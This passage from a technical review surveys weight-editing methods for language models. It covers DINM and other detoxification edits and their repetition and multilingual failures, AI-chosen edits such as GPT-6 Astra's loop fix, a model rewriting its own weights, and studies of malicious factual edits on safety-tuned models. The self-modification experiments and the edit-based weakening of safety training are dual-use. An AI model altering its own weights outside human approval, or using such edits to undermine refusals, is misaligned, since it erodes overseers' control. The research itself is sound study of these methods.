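3. Tune that layer's down-projection for ten steps of gradient descent, and leave all other weights unchanged.

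The tuning minimises

L = −c log P(safe reply) + KL,

where c is 0.1 and KL measures how far the model's output probabilities on a harmless question have moved from the original ones. DINM also adds a short instruction to the end of every request, which tells the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this procedure chose layer 29 of 32 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test cases and a later layer for the rest. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model without safety tuning, it always chose the last layer. The distance measure may favour late layers whatever the text is about, because every layer adds to the residual stream and differences can build up.

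In the original 2024 tests, each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Defence generalisation rose from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral. FT-L, which fine-tunes the MLP in one layer chosen by causal tracing, reached 74.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 57.4% on Mistral.

### What the layer and the instruction contributed

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of DINM to see what each one contributed. The table averages defence success with the four generalisation scores.

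| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Instruction only | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Edit only | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Edit and instruction (DINM) | 88.6% | 96.6% |
| DINM at a random layer | 80.3% | 67.9% |

The instruction alone produced nearly half of the total gain on Llama and about half on Mistral, so the headline results overstate the effect of the weight change.

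The last row may also overstate the importance of the choice of layer. For Mistral, the random layer's scores are identical to those for layer 1 in a separate test, and layer 1 was the worst of the three alternatives tried. The other two, layers 15 and 31, scored 76.7% and 77.6%. Even at layer 31, next to the chosen layer, the edited model replied safely to only 75.6% of the prompts used for the edits. This suggests the tuning was too weak at that layer, so more steps or a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

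Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the source of toxic text, while ordinary safety training only steers the model around it. In Mistral, safety training changed the inputs to the down-projection matrix that DINM edits, but hardly changed its weights. DINM made those weights 2.72% less similar to a direction associated with toxicity. It left the inputs unchanged, but it changes nothing before that matrix, so the inputs on the same text would be unchanged whether or not it erased anything. The only evidence for erasure is therefore the small shift in the weights, and Wang and colleagues call their explanation hypothetical.

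### Damage that knowledge tests missed

Some safe replies from models edited with DINM were poor. In examples from Mistral, the model refused and then repeated the same sentence about the law several times. It also refused some ordinary questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. Wang and colleagues acknowledged both problems but judged the overall side effects relatively minor.

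In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added harmless instructions to the SafeEdit tests and found much worse damage. They scored how similar in meaning each edited model's replies were to those it gave before editing. Their fluency score falls when text becomes repetitive. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Defence generalisation | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency |
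|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.0% | – | 7.89 |
| FT-L | 90.6% | 64.7% | 6.42 |
| DINM | 99.4% | 3.9% | 1.20 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6% | 95.4% | 8.07 |
| ToxEdit without its classifier | 99.3% | 6.7% | 2.47 |

DINM had the highest defence generalisation but nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow harmless instructions. This damage did not show up in the usual general tests, where trivia accuracy fell by less than two points and the summarisation score barely changed. DINM did less damage to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, where similarity on harmless requests was 66.2%.

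Lu and colleagues' ToxEdit keeps the original down-projection and tunes a copy of it. A classifier reads the model's internal state and switches to the copy when a request looks harmful. This works well, but the last row shows that the edited layer is no safer for ordinary use than DINM's. The classifier protects harmless requests by sending them through the original down-projection.

### Pseudo-detoxification

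A safety classifier may count a model's output as a success when the model only repeats one word, because the output contains no harmful advice. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "pseudo-detoxification". It tests DINM and FT-M, an improved version of FT-L, on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. It does not specify whether these were base or chat versions, so the results may not all apply to safety-tuned models.

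The degeneration detector splits each reply into tokens and flags three patterns: one token making up most of the reply, repeated phrases covering much of it, or a loop of nearly identical tokens at the end. The rules are conservative so that ordinary repetition does not trigger them. The detector therefore misses other failures, such as a fluent but irrelevant reply. The study did not test whether edited models refused harmless requests.

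The first experiment used 50 SafeEdit cases, with ten steps of DINM at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Unsafe replies almost disappeared, but most models' replies became severely repetitive, and Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable degeneration.

This learning rate was high for some models. Wang and colleagues had used it for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but had used a rate 50 times smaller for Mistral. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried five learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, with 1 to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe replies and more repetition. On Mistral-7B, low learning rates reduced unsafe replies only gradually, and repetition rose at the same time. FT-M showed a similar trade-off even on Qwen2-7B, so that model's resistance to repetition depended partly on the editing method.

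For the remaining tests, Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures and chose the settings with the fewest failures for each model and method. The best DINM settings ranged from two steps at a low learning rate for Mistral-7B to 13 steps at a rate ten times higher for the two Qwen models. These settings did not always carry over to a different set of English prompts, where the results differed from those seen during tuning. Dong and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the method is fragile.

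### Ten edits to one model

Dong and colleagues tested how refusal edits accumulate by applying DINM edits for ten SafeEdit cases to the same model, one case at a time, and retesting all ten cases after each edit. If the edits worked together, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Improved at first, then worsened after more than eight edits |
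| Ministral-8B | Unsafe replies increased, without noticeable repetition |
| Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | Repetition increased sharply |

The test used only one random order of edits, so another order might have changed the results for individual models. But a method that works only for some orders would be hard to rely on.

DINM failed much sooner than the factual editors, which typically lasted a few hundred sequential edits even without a record of earlier keys. This is probably because a factual edit mainly affects prompts about one subject, while a refusal edit is meant to affect a wide range of requests. Each new DINM edit can therefore interfere with all the earlier ones, and the loss has no term to preserve them.

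### Edits in other languages

To test edits outside English, Dong and colleagues built mSafeEdit, which contains 100 cases in nine languages. They took 60 cases from SafeEdit and 40 from LinguaSafe, another safety test set, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate them into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. The same model judged the replies.

When the editing and test languages matched, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently across all nine languages. On other models, DINM was much less effective, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and made Ministral less safe in some languages. Edits made in English usually transferred poorly to other languages, and DINM on Qwen2-7B was again the main exception.

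The study gives exact counts for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese. The table shows unsafe replies out of 100, not including repetitive ones.

| Method | Language of edit | Language of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 |
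| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 |

Two human annotators checked these replies, and their labels agreed with Gemini's in at least 95% of cases. With FT-M, editing in English made the model safer in Chinese than editing in Chinese did, so the language of the edit is only part of the problem. The Chinese FT-M edit hardly worked even in Chinese, perhaps because its settings were tuned on English examples.

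### Sparse editing of safety neurons

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to transfer English safety behaviour directly by changing only the neurons (hidden units of an MLP) that respond to harmful requests. They change the weights that feed into these units, whereas DINM changes the down-projection that comes after them.

Liang and colleagues find the neurons by running harmful and harmless prompts through the model and comparing each neuron's average activation on the two sets. They select a neuron if the difference is more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer, or if it is large compared with the neuron's own variation from prompt to prompt. They repeat this for each language, using translated prompts. The selected neurons overlap more between widely used languages than between languages with little training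 data.

In a preliminary test, amplifying the English safety neurons made the model safer in several languages, but the effect varied. Where a language relies on different neurons, amplification strengthens a pattern that does not match the English one. The weight edit tries to correct the pattern itself. Let the columns of X be the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the other language, H its inputs for harmless prompts, and Y the safety neurons' activations for the corresponding harmful prompts in English. If W is the part of the weight matrix that feeds the safety neurons, the gap to close is D = Y − WX. The edit Δ minimises

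|ΔX − D|² + γ|ΔH|² + λ|Δ|².

The first term moves the activations towards the English pattern, the second protects harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = DXᵀ(XXᵀ + γHHᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

This update is close to MEMIT's, but uses harmless prompts in place of ordinary keys. The method then reduces Δ to a low-rank matrix. The formula leaves out the nonlinear function that follows these weights, so the match with English is only approximate.

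The equations describe an edit to one layer, which Liang and colleagues do not identify, and they list an extension to several layers as future work. The edit changes many neurons, apparently all in the same layer.

The tests covered seven Llama and Qwen models, with 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages and a separate safety model as the judge. The table shows unsafe replies from Llama-3.2-1B. MPO is an existing training method that also uses English to improve safety in other languages.

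| Language | Unedited | Sparse edit | MPO | MPO and sparse edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 61 | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Japanese | 149 | 81 | 78 | 66 |
| Thai | 69 | 30 | 23 | 10 |
| Indonesian | 104 | 38 | 70 | 22 |
| Bengali | 179 | 144 | 152 | 96 |
| Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 135 | 109 |

Across all eight languages, the sparse edit reduced unsafe replies from 28.3% to 17.5%. It helped much less in Bengali than in most other languages, and slightly increased unsafe replies in Hebrew. Unsafe Hebrew replies also rose on Llama-3.2-3B, from 39 to 46. MPO raised the Hebrew count on the 1B model even more, so the problem is not specific to weight editing. On all five Qwen models, the sparse edit reduced unsafe replies in every language.

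General ability changed little on most models. Llama-3.2-1B scored 18.6% on multilingual mathematics before the edit and 18.4% after it, so the edit probably did not reduce the model to repetition. On a multilingual knowledge test, it scored 26.5% before the edit, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have shown any damage. Liang and colleagues did not check for repetition or for refusals of harmless requests.

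The exact choice of neurons may not matter much. Selecting them with a different method, based on a trained classifier, reduced unsafe replies further, to 14.9%. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would show whether the edit has to target safety neurons at all.

### Removing toxic directions from many layers

The clearest examples of detoxification at several depths aim to reduce toxic language, such as insults and obscenities. Refusing harmful requests is a different goal, since a model can give dangerous instructions in polite language. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS, which looks for directions in the residual stream that carry toxic content and stops the MLPs from writing along them.

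The method starts with pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer to be edited, it subtracts the internal vector for the non-toxic sentence from the one for its toxic partner. It then removes the average direction of the non-toxic sentences, which mostly reflects common words. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the remaining differences, gives the toxic directions v₁, …, vₖ. The edit is

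W′ = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.

If the only toxic direction is (1, 0), ProFS changes a value of (3, 4) to (0, 4), whatever key produced it. ProFS thus restricts what the layer can write for any key, whereas ROME restricts which keys an edit responds to. One reason to edit several layers with ProFS is that any unedited MLP can still add the toxic direction to the residual stream. Attention modules can also add it, since ProFS does not change them.

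On the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, ProFS lowered the toxicity score on difficult prompts from 48.0% to 26.8% using 500 sentence pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, reached 36.4% with 2,000 pairs. ProFS still lowered the score to 28.2% when half the pairs had their toxic and non-toxic labels swapped. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference, which does not affect the directions the decomposition finds.

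Uppaal and colleagues compared several ranges of layers. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |

Editing every layer made the model much worse at predicting text without making it less toxic. Editing only the lower layers made it far more toxic. The position of the edited layers mattered more than their number.

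They also edited layers 11–24 one at a time and measured the change in the probabilities of selected words. The sum of these changes nearly equalled the change from editing all the layers together. This suggests that one layer can supply only part of the effect, and that the upper layers do not interfere much with one another. However, the test measured the probabilities of selected words, not the toxicity of whole replies.

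### One toxic subspace for the whole model

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, proposed replacing the separate directions for each layer with a single set for the whole model. Their later paper, *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), explains this choice with a finding from the small base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base. ProFS's main direction corresponded to toxic words in the middle layers, but usually to unrelated words in the lowest and highest layers. Editing those layers separately would therefore remove directions that have little to do with toxicity.

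Duan and colleagues' method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from every layer and ranks them by how many of their most closely associated words appear on a list of offensive terms. It combines the top-ranked directions into one subspace and removes that subspace from every MLP. They report that, across six models, GLOSS reduces toxicity more than ProFS does and preserves general ability.

One of their arguments for a shared subspace is weak. They took a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100, added it to the average states of other layers, and found that the results corresponded to toxic words. But they used the same output matrix to read every layer, so a vector that large would probably produce the same words wherever they added it. The similarity between layers is better evidence. The toxic directions in some neighbouring layers, such as 20 and 21 in Qwen3, were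 almost identical. Others were quite different, which is why GLOSS keeps several directions.

They also show why removing individual memory cells is not enough to detoxify a model. Switching off the 500 most toxic columns of the down-projections lowered the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.08 on GPT-2 medium and 0.04 on Qwen3. The remaining columns can still combine to produce toxic text, partly because a column that favours harmless words can favour toxic ones when its activation is negative.

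### One site or several

None of these studies compares editing one site with editing several in the same safety-tuned model, using the same data and method. DINM's tests compare edits to one layer with edits to another, the sparse edit apparently stays within one layer, and the ProFS comparison uses a small base model and measures offensive language. It is therefore unclear whether editing several layers would make refusals more reliable.

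The ProFS results suggest that adding layers indiscriminately would be a mistake, but also that several upper layers can each contribute to a change in behaviour. Sharing DINM's change among layers 28–32 might allow a smaller change in each layer and so reduce repetition, as spreading an edit reduces side effects in MEMIT. But MEMIT's formula limits the disturbance to ordinary keys in every layer, while DINM's only protection is a penalty based on one harmless question. Extra layers could therefore just as easily give the tuning more ways to damage the model.

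A direct test could apply DINM to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at its usual layer, at each neighbouring layer, and at all these layers together. Tuning the learning rate separately for each version would avoid the problem in the original layer comparison. The test would also need to count repetitive replies and refusals of harmless requests, since DINM's broken version of this model would have ranked first on defence generalisation alone.

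## Repetition loops: a behavioural edit in two layers chosen by an AI

Some detoxification edits left chat models repeating themselves. In an experiment at MIT in November 2026, an AI chose where to edit another model to remove repetition. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra edited two layers, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers call this weight-space programming.

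### The fault and the search for its cause

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, it often rechecks the same step until it runs out of tokens. The MIT team allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, and the unedited model reached that limit on 93.0% of its MATH-500 answers. Qwen's developers warn of these loops in the model's documentation.

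Astra could run Python code on the weights and request up to 50 runs of the model, each covering as many as several hundred examples. The prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, as ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, points out. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to reconstruct what Astra did next:

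1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran the texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer.
3. It subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones, and scaled the difference to length one. This is the loop direction, u.
4. It changed columns of the down-projections in layers 15 and 19 (of 24) to counteract that direction.

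Each column w holds the vector that one neuron writes to the residual stream. The edit is

w′ = w − α(uᵀw)u.

With α = 1, this removes the part of the column that lies along u, as ProFS does with toxic directions. A larger α reverses that part. If u is (1, 0), the column (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) when α = 1 and (−15, 4) when α = 6. The neuron then counteracts the loop whenever it is active, and does so more strongly as its activity increases.

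Astra tried several versions of the edit in layers 15 and 19, each on a fresh batch of practice problems. The model solved about 9% of the problems without an edit, 12.5% with an edit along a random direction, and far more with edits along u.

| Strength (α) | Columns changed in each layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 3,584 | 33% |
| 2 | All 3,584 | 43% |
| 3 | All 3,584 | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

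The final edit used the 64 neurons in each of the two layers that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. Each neuron's column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

Astra took about 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. The session lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

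### Results and controls

| Measure | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Both models used the same sampling settings, including a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, ran the published edited model with these settings and got a similar result, 55.7%, or 52.1% counting only finished answers. Barry measured 50.9%.

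The edited model still needs a high token limit. Its answers averaged nearly 22,000 tokens in Syed's run, and its score would have been 6.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 27.5% with a limit of 16,384.

The random-direction control suggests that the choice of u matters, but it is fairly weak. A random direction accounts for only about a thousandth of a column's squared length on average, so that control's edit probably also changed the weights less. Every trial that Barry lists edits layers 15 and 19 together, so the trials don't show what either layer would do alone, or whether another pair would work equally well.

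It is also unclear how reliably Astra finds a good edit. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that each budget of model runs had only one session. With 25 runs instead of 50, the edit raised MATH-500 to just 14.1%, and IFEval reached 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% from the ten-run session.

### Removing a habit and inserting a fact

A factual edit stores a new answer under one subject's key. The loop edit adds no answers but removes a tendency to loop that kept the model from finishing, so it should affect every kind of prompt on which the model loops. The gain on IFEval is therefore desirable generalisation, even though a factual edit that changed as many unrelated answers would have failed on specificity. One could test the loop edit's specificity by prompting the model for text that ought to repeat, such as a song with a chorus.

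The improved mathematics score may not reflect new knowledge of mathematics. With thinking off, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 in Syed's test, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run that found 44–52% at the same token limit as the MIT tests. Astra's edit did not help in that mode, and the edited model scored 37.2%. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

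In thinking mode, the score depends on both finishing the reasoning and getting it right. In Syed's run, the edited model finished in 67.8% of cases and was right in 76.8% of those, which gives the 52.1% score.

### Other sites that stop the same loops

Syed provided the gradient baseline that the MIT experiment lacked. The method ranks weights by the size of their gradients on the model's own correct answers, then trains only the highest-ranked ones. These were mostly in attention output matrices in layers 0–2, far from Astra's sites. Training 1,398 of them raised accuracy with a 4,096-token limit from 15.4% to between 41% and 45%, while training the same number of randomly placed weights gave 16.3%. But training 139,750 randomly placed weights, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4%, so the choice of site hardly mattered for stopping the loops when that many weights were trained.

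Much of Syed's edit acts on neurons whose activity barely changes from token to token, so it adds nearly the same vector at every token. The push from Astra's edit, by contrast, depends on the input. Syed found it 40–56% stronger on looping text than on reasoning that finished.

Combining the edits worked better than either alone. The table uses the MIT settings and counts only finished, correct answers.

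| Edit | MATH-500 | Reached the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Syed's, 139,750 weights at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's plus Syed's 139,750 at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

At full strength, Syed's larger edit cut the combined model's reasoning too short, and the score fell to 49.7%. Changes at different sites can therefore help each other, but only if their strengths are balanced.

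Barry kept Astra's layers and direction but replaced the search for columns with a linear program. The program finds the smallest set of changes that pushes looping tokens away from u while barely moving productive ones. Eight columns per layer were enough to score 51.7% on MATH-500, so most of Astra's 64 were unnecessary. This result doesn't test Astra's choice of layers.

Testing layers 15 and 19 separately would be informative, but it might understate each layer's contribution. When Syed split the 1,398-weight edit into two parts, each part alone let the model finish about 65 of 500 answers, while the whole edit let it finish about 342. Syed suggests that the push works only above a threshold. If Astra's edit behaves the same way, each layer could have almost no effect alone and still be essential to the pair. In ProFS, by contrast, the effects of editing single layers nearly added up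 to the effect of editing them all.

### A model that edits its own weights

Later in November, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights instead of relying on a stronger editor. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a copy of its weights and its graded answers to practice problems, and allowed it 20 model runs and 200 runs of Python code. It could replace any weight matrix or vector except the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer. It could not use gradients, multiply a whole matrix by one number, or make the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

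The model again focused on answers that ran out of tokens. In one early session, it compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers and edited layers 56 and 48, because the states differed most in the late layers. Those edits mostly made the model worse. It then tried layer 8, where the difference was smaller, and a slight change there helped. DINM also picks the layer with the largest difference, and this session shows that such a rule can lead to a poor choice of layer.

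Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which the model saw how its edit performed on reserved practice problems before deciding whether to submit it. It submitted three edits. The table shows their gains over the original model's 57.2% on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem.

| Session | Sites | Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early session | Layer 8, both output matrices | Removed 5% of one direction | 1.1 |
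| 1 | Seven linear-attention layers | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Layer 63, both output matrices | Subtracted one direction five times over | 4.0 |
| 8 | All 48 linear-attention layers | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 | 6.6 |

Linear attention keeps a running summary of the earlier text. According to the model's explanation, raising the time-step bias makes that summary fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1% in session 8.

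The largest gain therefore came from changing one type of parameter equally in every layer that has it. No test on the unseen problems compared this with the same change in fewer layers, so the result does not show that changing all 48 layers was necessary.

Session 2 edited the last layer. ROME fails there because no later attention can carry its change to the token from which the model predicts the next word. A behavioural edit doesn't need later attention because it acts at every token, including that one.

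Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights and differed only in random seed, so the gains did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the one before, but in a different order the same edits would have made accuracy fall. The check on reserved problems was also a poor guide to which edit was best. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, but 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the unseen problems.

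### Repairing a known fault

In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of the down-projection in layer 30 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 unseen problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, given only the information that some values were corrupt.

The AI compared the largest weight in each output matrix it checked with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The AI then capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others. Fan and colleagues tested the two parts of the repair separately.

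| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Cap in the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Cap in the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% |
| Full repair, all 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| Original model | 58.5% |

Editing the 19 unnecessary sites caused a loss of 22 points, which is clear evidence that an AI can find the right site and still edit too many others. However, this fault was unusually easy to find because it left an outlier in the weights, and an ordinary unwanted behaviour may not leave one.

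Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. Nearly all of the 2B model's code failed, and it made no edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. Its accuracy fell to zero in all 17 of its comparison tests, but it withdrew its changes only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect any damage. The edit it submitted lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

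Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. At the token limit used for every model size, the 27B model also failed to find a useful edit, though it recognised this and withdrew. Its successful self-edits came from sessions with a lower limit, which allowed more tests.

### What an AI adds to site selection

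Causal tracing needs a known answer whose probability it can measure, and gradient methods need examples of the desired output. An AI can instead begin with a request as vague as "better at mathematics", read the failed answers, form a hypothesis and write texts that isolate the fault. Writing these texts may be the most valuable step, since ZhiW found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real answers. An AI can also change its approach after a failed test, as the 27B model did when it moved to layer 8.

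Astra worked on Qwen through Python programs, as Honnibal (2026) stresses in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, so it did not need to understand raw weights just by looking at them. ZhiW describes the edit as a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes internal states along a chosen direction. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a skilled human researcher could have done the same.

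There is little evidence that an AI chooses better layers than simpler methods do. Syed's training took two to nine minutes and gave better results than Astra's edit at every token limit up to 16,384. A fair comparison would allow the same number of model runs for an AI, a gradient ranking and a plain search through the layers, and would repeat each method several times.

The effects on safety behaviour are also unknown, because the benchmarks in these experiments cover mathematics, code, instruction following and images, but not refusals. A model that finishes more of its answers might finish more harmful answers, but also more refusals. Fan and colleagues recommend a safety evaluation and human approval before anyone uses a self-edited model. That evaluation would have to count unfinished replies separately. If a judge counts an endless loop as safe, the unedited model will look safer than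 it is, and an edit that stops the loops will seem to weaken refusals even if it doesn't.

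## What factual edits do to a model's safety training

Factual edits rewrite weights that a chat model also uses when it refuses harmful requests, so safety tuning could make a model harder to edit, and factual edits could weaken its refusals. The evidence so far suggests that safety tuning does little to hinder editing. Whether factual edits weaken refusals is still mostly an open question, because the tests of ordinary factual edits did not count refusals, and the tests that counted harmful replies used other kinds of edits.

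### Editing success on safety-tuned models

Some chat models resist false statements in a prompt. *ScEdit* (2025) found that changing a fact through the prompt worked much less well on Claude 3.5 than on other commercial models. A weight edit changes what the model recalls, so there is no statement for the model to reject.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well malicious edits work on three instruction-tuned models. The table gives the results for false facts in single-step questions. Before editing, the models gave the false answer 21–24% of the time. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stayed the same after editing.

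| Model | Method | Edit success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 72.1% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ROME | 87.2% | 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 89.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 99.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 99.3% | 42.3% |

MEMIT did worst on Llama-3, but ROME succeeded almost every time on the same model, so the model's safety tuning did not block the edits. In a separate test with facts from multi-hop questions, ROME inserted 95.4% of the new facts into GPT-2 XL, which has no safety tuning, and 100% into Llama-3.

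### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, editing both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They also edited GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models. They tried seven methods, including ROME, MEMIT and PMET, and mostly applied CounterFact edits one at a time. They measured how editing affected the models' general abilities, rather than how often the edits succeeded.

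They concluded that most methods are safe for only a few dozen edits and that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly. The table shows some of the supporting results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Unedited | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 45.9% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEMIT | 45.2% | 46.8% | 44.9% |
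| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 62.3% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 53.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 62.3% | 38.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ROME | 53.5% | 41.2% | 18.8% |

The tuned Mistral model held up better than the base model under ROME but worse under MEMIT. The Llama-2 models hardly differed on MMLU, although the chat version kept more of its mathematical ability after 100 MEMIT edits. Its score on GSM8K fell from 20.3% to 18.5%, while the base model's fell from 14.4% to 9.9%.

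The ROME results for Llama-2 may contain an error. A single edit seemed to lower the chat model's GSM8K score from 20.3% to 15.3%, which is exactly the base model's score after one edit. The chat and base models then stayed within about a point of each other on nearly every test up to 100 edits. Someone may have used the base model in both runs by mistake, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

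Li and colleagues also concluded that editing harms larger models less, but their Pythia results do not show a steady trend. After ten ROME edits, the 1B model still scored about 25% on MMLU, roughly what guessing would give, while the 6.9B and 12B models fell below 3%.

*ALOE* (2026) later confirmed that instruction tuning does not prevent collapse. In its experiments, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact during long sequences of edits, on both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

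### Why GPT-J is a poor control

Many editing studies report results for both GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the models also differ in their training data, vocabulary, number of layers and MLP design. In Liu and colleagues' forward-replay experiments, for example, editing one layer worked much better on GPT-J than on the Llama model. Any of these differences could explain the gap, as could the researchers' choice to edit different layers in the two models.

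Comparing Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct would remove most of these differences, but the Instruct model also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers would need a third version, trained on the same helpful conversations but without examples of refusal. Instruction tuning does not always include much safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct had little, and the unedited model answered most harmful questions in one of the studies below.

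### Safety scores after a few dozen edits

Li and colleagues also reported that a few dozen edits can compromise safety, even in tuned models. They tested this with TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model labels statements as hateful or harmless. Neither test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B-chat.

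| Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 20 with ROME | 29.1% | 48.7% |
| 50 with ROME | 25.0% | 49.6% |
| 100 with ROME | 29.7% | 51.4% |
| 50 with MEMIT | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| 100 with MEMIT | 24.7% | 49.0% |

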